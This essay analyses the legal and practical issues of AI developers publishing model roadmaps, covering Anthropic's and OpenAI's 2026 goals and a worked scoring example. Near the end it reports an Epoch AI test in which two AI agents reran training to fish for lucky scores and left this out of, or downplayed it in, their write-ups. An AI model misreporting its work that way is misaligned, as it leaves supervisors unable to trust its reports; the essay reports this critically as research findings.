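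The legal protection for forecasts does not cover statements about the present. "We expect to release the model in spring" is a forecast, but "we have finished pre-training" is a statement of fact and has to be true. A roadmap that contains both should put them in separate sentences.

The safe harbour excludes initial public offerings, and it doesn't cover companies that are not yet filing regular reports with the SEC. This matters a lot at the moment, because the leading developers are at different stages:

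| Company | Status | Safe harbour for a new roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Went public in June 2026, raising $75 billion | Yes, with proper warnings |
| Anthropic | Filed publicly on October 26, 2026, and listed in November, raising $81.3 billion | Not during the offering; yes afterwards |
| OpenAI | Announced a confidential filing on June 8, 2026 | Not while it remains a private company |

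The amounts come from CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), OpenAI's status from ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026), and SpaceX's ownership of xAI from Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Anthropic priced its shares at $83 each, above its expected range, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026).

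So the same sentence about a future Claude model carried more legal risk in October than it would in December. The exclusion doesn't make every wrong forecast in an offering illegal. Courts can still take prominent warnings into account under an older doctrine, and an honest opinion isn't false just because events turn out differently. But a company is liable for a material falsehood in its registration statement even if the mistake was innocent.

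A company preparing an offering has a second reason to keep quiet, because American law restricts publicity that might raise interest in the shares before investors can read the prospectus. Anthropic's (2026) notice of June 1 was only a few sentences long, gave neither the number of shares nor the price, and cited the SEC rule that allows such notices. Another rule lets a private company keep publishing the kind of factual information it regularly gives customers. That rule doesn't cover forecasts, although the equivalent rule for companies that already file reports does. A lawyer would therefore probably advise a developer against publishing its first detailed roadmap in the months before it goes public, even if the roadmap were entirely about safety.

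Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is known mostly for its warnings to investors. Its section on risks is 69,800 words long, more than four times the length of Meta's, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, highlights several risks that concern models Anthropic hasn't built yet. Claude does a growing share of the company's research, including safety research, and misaligned behaviour could introduce weaknesses "into the training of future models". Anthropic also warns that it may become less able to measure how well aligned its models are.

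Anthropic's S-1 also describes a strategy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the core business plan as recursive self-improvement, with AI doing more and more of the work of building its successors. He says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this, and he puts its commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. The strategy is closer to OpenAI's goal of an automated researcher than to a schedule of models, but readers can probably learn more from it about the next three years than from a list of release dates.

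In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) argues that AI companies should have to write a second prospectus for people who aren't investors. He has a point, since the law requires Anthropic to disclose what might lower the value of its shares, and an accident that mainly hurt other people would count only to the extent that it also hurt the company. Still, Anthropic has more freedom than most companies to warn the public, because it is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' profits against its stated purpose and the interests of people it affects, so they could defend publishing a warning that reduced its sales.

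The law doesn't require even a listed company to publish a roadmap. In a 2024 case about the infrastructure company Macquarie, the Supreme Court ruled that investors can't sue over pure silence under the main anti-fraud rule, though they can still sue over half-truths. A developer is therefore fairly safe if it says nothing about its next model, but it could be sued if it announces impressive benchmark forecasts and leaves out a serious safety problem. This pushes cautious companies towards saying nothing, even though evaluators and hospitals need to know what is coming.

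Listed companies also can't tip off favoured investors, because the SEC's Regulation FD requires them to tell everyone at once. The rule is aimed at disclosures to shareholders and market professionals, and it lets companies share information with people who agree to keep it confidential, so it shouldn't stop a developer from briefing a testing institute or a group like METR.

### Consumer law and the delayed Siri

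Liability under American consumer law usually depends on whether a company's advertising would mislead a reasonable buyer about something that mattered to the purchase. A company isn't liable simply because a product is late, but it risks liability when it uses planned features to sell its current product.

In June 2024, Apple showed a version of Siri, its voice assistant, that could search a user's messages and take actions inside apps. It advertised these abilities that autumn while selling the iPhone 16. On March 7, 2025, Apple said they would take longer than it had thought, and it withdrew an advertisement that showed them working.

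Buyers sued Apple in federal court in San Jose that month, in *Landsheft v. Apple*, saying they had paid for features that didn't exist. Apple reportedly agreed in 2026 to settle for $250 million without admitting wrongdoing. In April 2025 the National Advertising Division, an industry body that reviews advertising, objected to Apple's use of the words "available now" for features that were not all available. Apple disagreed with some of its findings but agreed to follow its recommendations. In June shareholders sued in *Tucker v. Apple*, claiming the company had misled them about how soon the new Siri would be ready to help sell phones.

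Apple's original presentation in June 2024 was a kind of roadmap, and its customers would have had a much weaker complaint if the company had stopped there. The problem was the advertisements, which made an unfinished feature look like a reason to buy a phone now.

Tesla has had similar trouble. In August 2025 a federal judge allowed a group of California drivers to sue the company together over its claims that their cars already had all the hardware they needed to drive themselves. A claim about hardware is easier to attack in court than Tesla's optimistic dates, which get most of the attention, because it was either true or false on the day the driver paid.

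A roadmap is risky for an AI developer when it appears on the page where people buy subscriptions. Suppose a company sells an annual plan for $2,400 and says beside the button that subscribers will get its next model in the spring. If safety tests then delay the model until the following year, some subscribers will have paid for something they never received. The company could offer refunds, or tell customers clearly before they buy to judge the plan by the current model. If it does neither, it has one more reason to release the model on time whatever the tests show. A safety roadmap on a separate page where nothing is for sale carries much less risk.

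### Competition law

One worry for competition authorities is that a dominant company might announce a product it can't deliver ("vaporware") to stop customers from buying a rival's. The US government accused IBM of premature announcements in a case it brought in 1969 and dropped in 1982. In 1995 a federal judge, Stanley Sporkin, refused to approve a settlement with Microsoft partly because it didn't deal with vaporware, but an appeals court overruled him. A company is fairly safe from such claims as long as it believes its own announcement, even if the product is late.

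The other worry, which is more relevant to a safety roadmap, is that competitors might use public statements to coordinate. Companies in the same market can legally watch and react to each other, but it is illegal for them to agree to limit competition, and they can reach such an agreement without a secret meeting. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Valassis, which printed advertising inserts for newspapers and had one main rival. Its chief executive had used a conference call with stock analysts to set out how the two companies could end their price war. The Commission treated this as an invitation to collude and didn't need to show that the rival had accepted.

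A European case from 2016 shows how regulators distinguish announcements that inform customers from those that signal intentions to competitors. Fourteen container shipping companies announced planned price increases several weeks ahead, giving only the size of the increase. Customers couldn't work out what they would pay, and the companies could change their minds, so the European Commission suspected that the announcements mainly helped the companies test each other's intentions. The companies promised to publish fuller prices, no more than 31 days in advance, and to treat them as binding maximums.

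Competitors can break the law by agreeing on product plans, just as they can by agreeing on prices. In 2021 the Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. The agreement harmed customers and the public, who got dirtier cars. An agreement between AI developers to test for longer would presumably make the public safer, but it would also limit competition in product development, and a court might not accept a good motive as an excuse.

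In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report that mentioned a stronger internal model, "Model 2", and said, "We do not currently have plans to release this model externally", as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported. OpenAI was slowing down Astra at the time, but Anthropic did not ask competitors for anything in that statement. If Anthropic had instead written that it would hold back Model 2 for as long as OpenAI held back Astra, the public would have learned little more about the danger, but Anthropic would have been making OpenAI an offer.

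To stay on the right side of that line, a developer should decide its plans without discussing them with competitors first, and publish them where customers and defenders will see them. The content should be useful to those readers. A warning about hacking ability is useful to them, but a release date eighteen months away, with no other detail, is of more interest to a competitor than to a hospital. A safety disclosure should leave out prices and planned limits on supply. It also helps to record the reasons for publishing at the time, because a regulator may ask about them years later.

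Conditional promises are much harder, because a promise to pause if others pause is a sensible way to slow a race but also looks like an invitation to collude. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's prospectus comes close to such a promise by saying that the company won't slow its frontier work alone and that the whole industry would have to take part. Saying this in a prospectus helps, since securities law requires a company to tell investors about its strategy, but repeating it on an earnings call and naming a rival would be unwise.

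The safest way to make a conditional promise is through a government. American law protects companies that jointly ask for legislation, so developers can lobby together for a law requiring them all to pause. They can also ask the Justice Department to say in advance whether it would object to a particular plan, but a law would be safer because the department's letter wouldn't bind private plaintiffs or the European Commission.

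### The Mythos leak and the share prices

A leak can reveal a future model before the company chooses to announce it, as happened to Anthropic in March 2026. Fortune (2026) reported on March 26 that a draft blog post in an unsecured, searchable data store described a model called Claude Mythos with unprecedented cybersecurity risks. Anthropic confirmed that it was testing such a model with early customers and called it "a step change", according to Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic data leak reveals powerful, secret Mythos AI model*. According to solomonneas.dev's *Claude Mythos*, the store held nearly 3,000 unpublished files, two security researchers had found it independently, and Anthropic blamed human error in setting up its publishing system. The draft already had a publication date. Anthropic announced the model on April 7, twelve days after Fortune's report.

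Shares in security companies fell on Friday. By late morning, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had lost 5%, and Okta and Zscaler 6% (Kumaresan, 2026, *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble*). Circlo gives slightly larger losses for several companies and a 4.5% fall in a fund that tracks the sector. Investors apparently feared that a model this good at finding flaws would replace some of what these companies sell. The investment bank Stephens thought the model might increase the threat, and so the need for security products.

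The leak itself may not explain the losses, since the same shares fell at least as far after announcements that Anthropic had planned. On February 20 it introduced a tool that scans software for flaws, and selling began within minutes, according to Benzinga's *Cybersecurity Stocks Are Cratering On AI Threat* (2026). B2B News' *Cybersecurity stocks slump on AI fears* (2026) reported that CrowdStrike and Zscaler each lost nearly 10% the following Monday. CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* describes shares falling again after Anthropic announced that it would work on security with leading technology companies, including several whose shares then dropped.

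| Anthropic news | Planned | Period | CrowdStrike | Zscaler | Palo Alto Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code scanner, February 20 | Yes | To February 24 | −17% | −11% | −8.6% |
| Mythos leak, March 26 | No | March 27, late morning | −5% | −6% | −5% |
| Security collaboration | Yes | One day | −7.5% | −11.4% | −3.9% |

These figures are a rough comparison. They cover different periods and include the movement of the wider market, and CRN mentions analysts' doubts about Zscaler as another possible cause. Still, the figures suggest that investors were reacting to what the models could do and would have sold whether the news came from a press release or an open database.

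### Trading on release dates

A leak or a secret release date also lets some people trade before everyone else. Anyone who found the Mythos draft on Wednesday could have bet against CrowdStrike's stock and made money on Friday, though there is no public evidence that anybody did.

There is some evidence of insiders betting on prediction markets, where people can bet on questions such as which company will have the best model at the end of the month or when a particular model will be released. Wired reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential information on such markets. OpenAI didn't say which bets were involved, so this doesn't prove that anyone traded on a release date, but hundreds of employees, testers and business partners know those dates in advance.

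US federal rules on commodities and derivatives forbid the use of stolen confidential information, and regulators apply them to prediction markets. Employees can also break the law by using confidential information from work to trade in another company's shares. In 2024 a jury found Matthew Panuwat, a former employee of the drug maker Medivation, liable for insider trading because he bought options in a similar company after learning that Medivation was about to be sold. An AI researcher who bet against a security company the day before a powerful new model came out might be in much the same position.

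Scheduled disclosure would probably do very little about the falls in share prices, and it isn't obvious that it should. If a new model really does make a company's products less valuable, the company's shares ought to fall. If investors are overreacting, more detail might calm them, but they sold after the February announcement even though it was detailed.

A fixed publication schedule would do more to reduce unfair trading. Governments publish employment figures at a set minute and restrict who can see them beforehand, because markets react strongly to them. A developer could likewise publish its roadmap four times a year, after the stock market closes, and ban staff from trading in affected companies during the weeks before. Once a release date is public, nobody can profit from knowing it, but insiders could still profit from knowing that it is about to change. The developer would therefore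 have to announce delays promptly instead of saving them for the next quarter.

Publishing a schedule can't prevent a badly configured database from exposing a draft, but it can mean that the draft reveals less that is new. OpenAI took this approach with its stock market filing in June, which it announced because it expected the news to leak, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026). If Anthropic had said in early March that it was testing a model with much stronger hacking abilities, and had included advice for defenders, security shares might well have fallen three weeks earlier, but hospitals and small companies would have had those three weeks to start on their updates.

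## Writing a roadmap and checking it against results

A developer that has set fixed publication dates still has to decide what to publish. It can work out, in order, what the roadmap is for, what the company knows, who should see each item, how to express uncertainty, how to tell whether a statement came true, when to update the roadmap, how to keep old versions, and who will grade the results.

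### Purpose, contents and audience

The first step is to decide what the roadmap is for, because that determines what the developer can leave out. A warning meant to help hospitals prepare for better hacking tools needs a description of the danger and some advice, but no compute figures. Evaluators need subjects and dates. Anthropic hoped that the public deadlines in its Frontier Safety Roadmap would make its departments cooperate, since many of its safety goals need several of them to work together. It also wanted other developers to publish goals that it could learn from.

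Next, the developer lists what it knows and labels each item as a measurement, plan, forecast, goal or commitment. Without the labels, staff may write something like "our next model will be safe and available this summer", which mixes a goal with a forecast.

Each item should then go to the widest audience that can use it without giving much help to an attacker or a competitor.

| Audience | What it should usually get |
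|---|---|
| Public | Dangers to prepare for, planned safeguards, rough timing, retirement dates |
| Vetted researchers | Subjects to test, the testing window, known problems with early versions |
| Regulator | Compute, training dates, cluster location, the probability of reaching each safety threshold |
| Staff and board | Training methods, promising research, weaknesses nobody has fixed |

A developer can state the same fact with different precision for different readers, such as by naming the quarter for the public and the week for evaluators. For the regulator's version, the developer can start from a free template that METR (2025) drew mainly from the EU Code of Practice, which includes a section for estimates of when models will reach higher risk tiers.

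Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses similar tiers for risk reports. At least 200 employees see the full text, and all staff with ordinary clearance see a version with minimal redactions. In the public version, Anthropic must disclose that each redaction exists and try to give a brief reason. A roadmap should mark its gaps in the same way so that readers can ask about them.

Even a properly marked redaction can remove the most useful part of a report. METR was free to publish its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence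 it could and couldn't discuss. An outside reviewer should get those rights in writing before it sees anything.

A badly chosen goal can discourage a company from looking for danger, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for changing its old thresholds. If a company promised in its roadmap that its next model would score below 20% on a virology test, staff would have a reason to run the test half-heartedly. It is better to promise to run a named test at full effort and publish the score, whatever it is.

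For security goals, the developer should publish the result it wants and keep the method private. For example, it could write, "By July, an outside team with four weeks and an ordinary employee's access will fail to copy our model's weights." That goal is useful to customers and governments, whereas a list of the company's monitoring tools would mainly help a thief. If the team does copy the weights, the company should tell the regulator immediately and the public once it has fixed the flaw.

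### Making the statements checkable

"Summer 2027" could mean that a company thinks it has a 55% chance of finishing by then, or a 95% chance. Two dates with probabilities are much clearer, such as a 70% chance by the end of September and a 90% chance by the end of December. They also show how long a delay the company considers possible. Since developers have met most of their near dates and missed most of their distant ones, the two dates should be further apart for a model that is further away.

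Every forecast also needs a resolution criterion, a test fixed in advance for deciding whether the forecast came true. The criterion should define the event, give a deadline and name who will settle doubtful cases. "Release", for instance, could mean general sale or a preview for ten companies.

A company can grade its forecast by the test it originally chose and still base its safety decision on the best evidence available. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on prespecified evaluations to decide whether a model was close to a dangerous threshold, because it thought they might miss new risks or be too cautious, and because its most accurate tests kept changing. Those are good reasons not to let an old test decide whether a model is safe.

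The quarterly schedule that limits unfair trading is probably frequent enough for other readers too, if the company also publishes an update within a few days of any important change. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its comprehensive model assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to favour frequent testing over thorough testing. But revising a roadmap takes much less work than a comprehensive assessment. If nothing has changed, the company should publish a dated note confirming this, because outsiders otherwise can't tell steady progress from neglect.

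The company should keep old versions online with their dates, next to a log of every change and the reason for it. For the confidential version, it can publish a hash, a short code that is computed from the text and changes if anyone alters a word. An auditor can later use the hash to confirm that the company hasn't rewritten its forecasts.

Someone outside the company should grade its roadmap against the results. Anthropic's rules for choosing reviewers for its risk reports would suit a roadmap too. Reviewers must know how AI tests can mislead, and must have no financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there. They also shouldn't belong to a team whose income and reputation depend entirely on working with AI companies. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days, including on whether its redactions were reasonable.

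Forecasts with probabilities can get a numerical grade. The usual one is the Brier score:

$$B = (p - o)^2$$

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

A company can't expect to improve its score by exaggerating. If it believes it has a 70% chance and says so, its expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If it says 90% to please investors, its expected score worsens to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. However, it can improve its score by choosing easy questions. A 99% forecast that it will publish a system card would score 0.0001 if correct, but would be useless to readers. The grader should therefore help choose the questions, or compare the company's scores with those of informed outsiders on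 the same questions.

### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic first set its goals in February 2026. It logs every change on the roadmap page and keeps the original wording of closed or changed goals in *Previous goals*. The table covers every goal up to October 19, 2026. The log shows no date changes for the open goals.

| Goal | Set | Original target | Changes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
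| Internal report on how long to keep customers' data | February | April 1, 2026 | None | Met early, on March 29 |
| Choose and start ambitious security projects | February | April 1, 2026 | None | Met; reported on April 2 |
| Policy proposals for governments | February | July 1, 2026 | None | Met; declared on July 8 |
| Keep training in line with Claude's constitution | February | October 1, 2026 | Publication rule reworded on July 10 | Partly met and retired on October 19 |
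| Internal red-teaming that matches the bug bounty | February | January 1, 2027 | None | Met early, on October 6 |
| Mock secure research environment, first phase | April | May 15, 2026 | Moved on May 5 to September 30 | Moved, then broadly met |
| Prototype for proving which model produced an output | April | September 30, 2026 | Renamed | Met |
| Broad security improvements | February | July 1, 2027 | Two areas added on October 19 | Open |
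| Automated investigation of attacks | February | January 1, 2027 | None | Open |
| "Eyes on everything" monitoring of AI development | February | January 1, 2027 | None | Open |
| Proposal on embedding outside evaluators | October | December 15, 2026 | None | Open |
| Proposal on the pace of AI development | October | January 15, 2027 | None | Open |

This is a respectable record, and anyone can reconstruct it because Anthropic kept the old wording. It even logged the correction of a mistyped date. But one goal it met was only to write an internal report, and another was only to choose some projects. Anthropic had said it was "highly confident" about both. The report was supposed to lead to further goals, but Anthropic decided in May not to set any, saying that the work would continue through other internal processes.

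The red-teaming goal was much better. Anthropic pays outsiders for jailbreaks that get past the filters on its models, and in February it said it would develop an internal method at least as good as all of them combined. It was only moderately confident that it would succeed. By October an automated system had beaten the best human submission in 23 of 24 comparisons (eight questions, each tested against three generations of filter) and tied the other. The system took one or two days, while the humans took weeks or months. Anthropic could report all this without explaining how to break a filter.

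The criterion was still a bit loose, because Anthropic had to judge whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than those from the bounty. Beating the best human answer to each question is strong evidence, but it is not quite the same as beating all the participants' findings combined. The security goal due in July 2027 is looser, because Anthropic aims for "a strong majority" of a list of improvements. Without revealing any method, Anthropic could say how many items are on the list and how many would count as success.

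Anthropic handled the mock research environment fairly well. Ten days before the deadline, it announced that the project would take four and a half months longer because staff were needed for broader security work. It also said it had become sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it was planning to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future", but it had done little of the physical security work that the exercise was supposed to include.

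The old wording is most useful for the goal on Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave. In February Anthropic planned to update the public constitution within 90 days of changing the internal one. In July it "clarified" that the 90 days would start when it deployed a model trained on the new version. Training and testing a model take time, so the clarification also made the deadline later.

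By the time Anthropic retired this goal, it had kept the constitution public and made interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, part of its alignment assessments. But it had tested its safety arguments less extensively than it intended. It had also, reasonably, stopped routinely checking samples of training data against the constitution because the checks found nothing that its existing reviews had missed. Oddly, Anthropic had expected interpretability to be the harder part of the assessments and had expressed high confidence in the rest, which seems to have included the testing that fell short.

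Anthropic gives its confidence in words, so any score depends on how a grader converts them to numbers. Suppose "highly confident" means 90% and "moderate confidence" means 70%. The data report and the choice of projects then score 0.01 each, and red-teaming scores 0.09. The constitution goal scores 0.49 if the grader treats it as a 70% forecast that failed, which makes the average of the four 0.15. If the grader counts the goal as met, the average is 0.05. Because this one decision can triple the average, there is good reason to have someone outside the company make it.

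Updates were also irregular. Anthropic published none between July 29 and October 19, although three goals fell due on September 30 and October 1.

Anthropic's forecast that automated research is plausible "as soon as early 2027" cannot be graded as written because it has no probability and no end date. Even automation arriving in 2035 would not contradict it. Anthropic does define the event in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Either its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automated research. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. If more compute and better algorithms normally make training nine times more effective each year, they would have to make it 81 times more effective in one year.

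Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July. According to Williams and Freund, the February version required two years of 2018–2024 progress in one year. The July version excludes cases where AI greatly speeds up research but something else slows it down, so the overall pace doesn't change. That may well be a better definition, since the threshold is meant to capture runaway self-improvement. But a forecaster who changes a definition should still grade earlier forecasts by the definition they were made under.

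*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also estimated that AI's own research work probably explained most of the speed-up. The central estimate is so close to a doubling that the choice of baseline might decide whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold.

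Williams and Freund object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. The goals also aren't binding, and Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could at least have committed to minimum staffing or spending on them. Anthropic calls them "public goals against which we will openly grade our progress". It says it can't bind itself to everything it recommends for the industry, because a developer that stopped while others went ahead would lose ground to less careful companies. It also argues that no well-established organizations exist to carry out broad outside reviews.

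The argument about competitors is a reason not to promise an unconditional pause, but a much weaker reason not to promise to finish an internal security project, which no rival can prevent. The argument about reviewers has weakened too. Between May and November 2026, METR published three reviews of sections of Anthropic's risk reports. Those reports have to discuss changes to the roadmap and any missed goals, so a reviewer could grade the goals in the same review. Anthropic has also said that it will embed independent evaluators in the company, who would be well placed to check a result like the 24 comparisons.

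### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI set a clear date, September 2026, for its goal of building a research intern, but at first gave no clear test for whether it had met that goal. In October 2025 Sam Altman described an "automated AI research intern" running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, and admitted that OpenAI might fail completely. By March 2026 the company had a way to measure success. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described an "autonomous" intern that could handle tasks that would take a person a few days.

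On September 6, 2026, OpenAI said it had reached the goal. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The measure of a few days was at least five months old by then. Limiting the goal to well-defined tasks under human direction makes it easier than the word "autonomous" had suggested, though human interns also need direction. OpenAI did not return to the number of GPUs.

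| Measure | What OpenAI reported | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | By mid-August the median researcher used over $600 of AI a day, and the 90th percentile over $7,000 | An agent can be expensive and unsuccessful |
| Agent time | 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday | Running time includes failed work |
| Experiments | More per experimenter in August than in any month since January 2025 | Available compute had also grown |
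| Task success | Generally rose from January to July | Over half of successful tasks of four to eight hours needed human intervention |

OpenAI didn't set a pass mark for any of these measures. The task success figures are closest to the definition, but OpenAI discussed in detail only tasks of four to eight hours, well short of a few days. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) criticizes OpenAI for setting the goal, writing the definition, taking the measurements and publishing the grade itself.

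OpenAI acknowledged some of the weaknesses, calling its measurements preliminary and saying that research as a whole was probably speeding up less than these figures suggest. It also sorted its agents' work using Epoch AI's list of more than sixty research tasks, so it couldn't choose categories that made the results look better. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of the agents' output.

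OpenAI had probably reached the goal as it defined it in September. But almost nothing short of an obvious failure would have forced it to admit a miss. In October 2025, it could have written that an outside group would choose 50 tasks that had each taken an OpenAI researcher two to five days, and that the system would have to complete at least half with no help after the initial instructions. Readers could then have debated whether half was enough before anyone knew the result.

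A month after OpenAI's announcement, Epoch AI published a test with a much less impressive result. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way to post-train a model, giving each agent 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Owen and Bye compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the paper on that method.

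On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, or 15% after accounting for how much its method slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only briefly in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out.

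This doesn't refute OpenAI's claim, because the task was harder than an intern's. The agents had to find an idea, build it, test it and decide what to try next with nobody directing them, which is closer to OpenAI's goal for March 2028. The test also covered only one invention, and OpenAI already had a stronger model, Astra. A good score wouldn't have shown that AI could run a whole research programme, either. The misleading write-ups do matter for an AI intern, though, because it saves less time if a supervisor has to recheck everything it reports. According to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, which draws on two case studies, most tests of AI researchers cover only narrow tasks whose success is easy to verify.

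Epoch AI's test also shows how quickly a resolution criterion can become outdated. By the time Owen and Bye had finished, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had come out, and both seemed to have learned about the human method in training. Astra got the highest score, apparently from memory, and neither model fully solved the task. If OpenAI wants a fair test of its automated researcher in March 2028, it should decide now how the problem will be chosen and let an outside group pick a new, unpublished one at the time.

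### A specimen entry

Suppose a company called Larkfield publishes the first version of its roadmap for a model called Heron 3 on January 11, 2027. The company promises to update the roadmap on April 12 and within five working days of any important change.

| Item | Public version | Regulator version |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP in total | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP for pre-training and 0.4 to 1.5 × 10^26 for reinforcement learning, mostly on software and laboratory planning |
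| Timing | 70% chance of general release between July 1 and September 30, 2027; 90% by December 31 | The same; pre-training from February 15 to April 30 and internal use from June 1 |
| Biology | 20% chance that Heron 3 reaches "High"; Larkfield is preparing safeguards as though it will | The same; chance that any Larkfield model reaches "High": 5% within 6 months, 25% within 12 and 60% within 24 |
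| Security | 75% chance that an outside team with four weeks and an employee's access fails to copy the weights before release | The same, with the team's name and dates; officials can read about known weaknesses at Larkfield's office |
| Reasons to delay | A "High" result without finished safeguards, or less than three weeks of outside testing on the final model | The same, with the test scores that would trigger a delay |
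| Older model | Heron 2 stays available for at least 12 months after Heron 3's release | The same |

Both versions define their terms. General release means any adult in the United States can buy access without individual approval. Two of three named outside experts will decide whether the model has reached "High", using the definition in force on January 11 even if Larkfield later changes its policy. Larkfield's lawyers would add warnings about specific risks.

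Larkfield tells only the regulator what its reinforcement learning will focus on, because rivals would want to know. Vetted evaluators would get the public version and a short list of subjects to prepare for, including laboratory planning.

In August, Larkfield decides to train Heron 3 further. Outside testers have to restart their three weeks of testing, and the model comes out on October 8. The 70% forecast has failed, so it scores 0.7² = 0.49. The experts agree that Heron 3 didn't reach "High", so the 20% forecast scores 0.2² = 0.04. The average is 0.265, slightly worse than the 0.25 Larkfield would have got by answering 50% both times. Two forecasts are too few to conclude much from, but twenty would begin to show whether the company is overconfident.

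Larkfield still followed its plan, because its list of reasons to delay included insufficient outside testing. The grader should record both the failed forecast and the kept promise. If Larkfield could cancel every forecast that failed because of a safety delay, its record would overstate how accurate its forecasts were.

### Signs of a poor roadmap

A reader can spot most bad roadmaps without any inside knowledge.

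- **Undated goals** are the easiest to spot. Phrases such as "as soon as" and "in the coming months" need an end date before anyone can call them wrong.
- **Criteria written afterwards** show up when a reader compares the definition in the announcement of success with the earliest one available. If the earlier statement has no definition, the company has graded itself against a test it chose after seeing the results.
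- **Silent edits** are harder to find. Readers can compare the current page with copies in a public web archive, and should be suspicious of a roadmap that has changed but has no log. They should also read the logged changes, because a company may describe a later deadline as a clarification.
- **Easy targets** include goals that require the company only to write a report, choose a project or "continue to invest". A perfect record is another warning. A company that gave 20 independent goals a 70% chance each, and was right about those chances, would meet all of them less than once in a thousand times.
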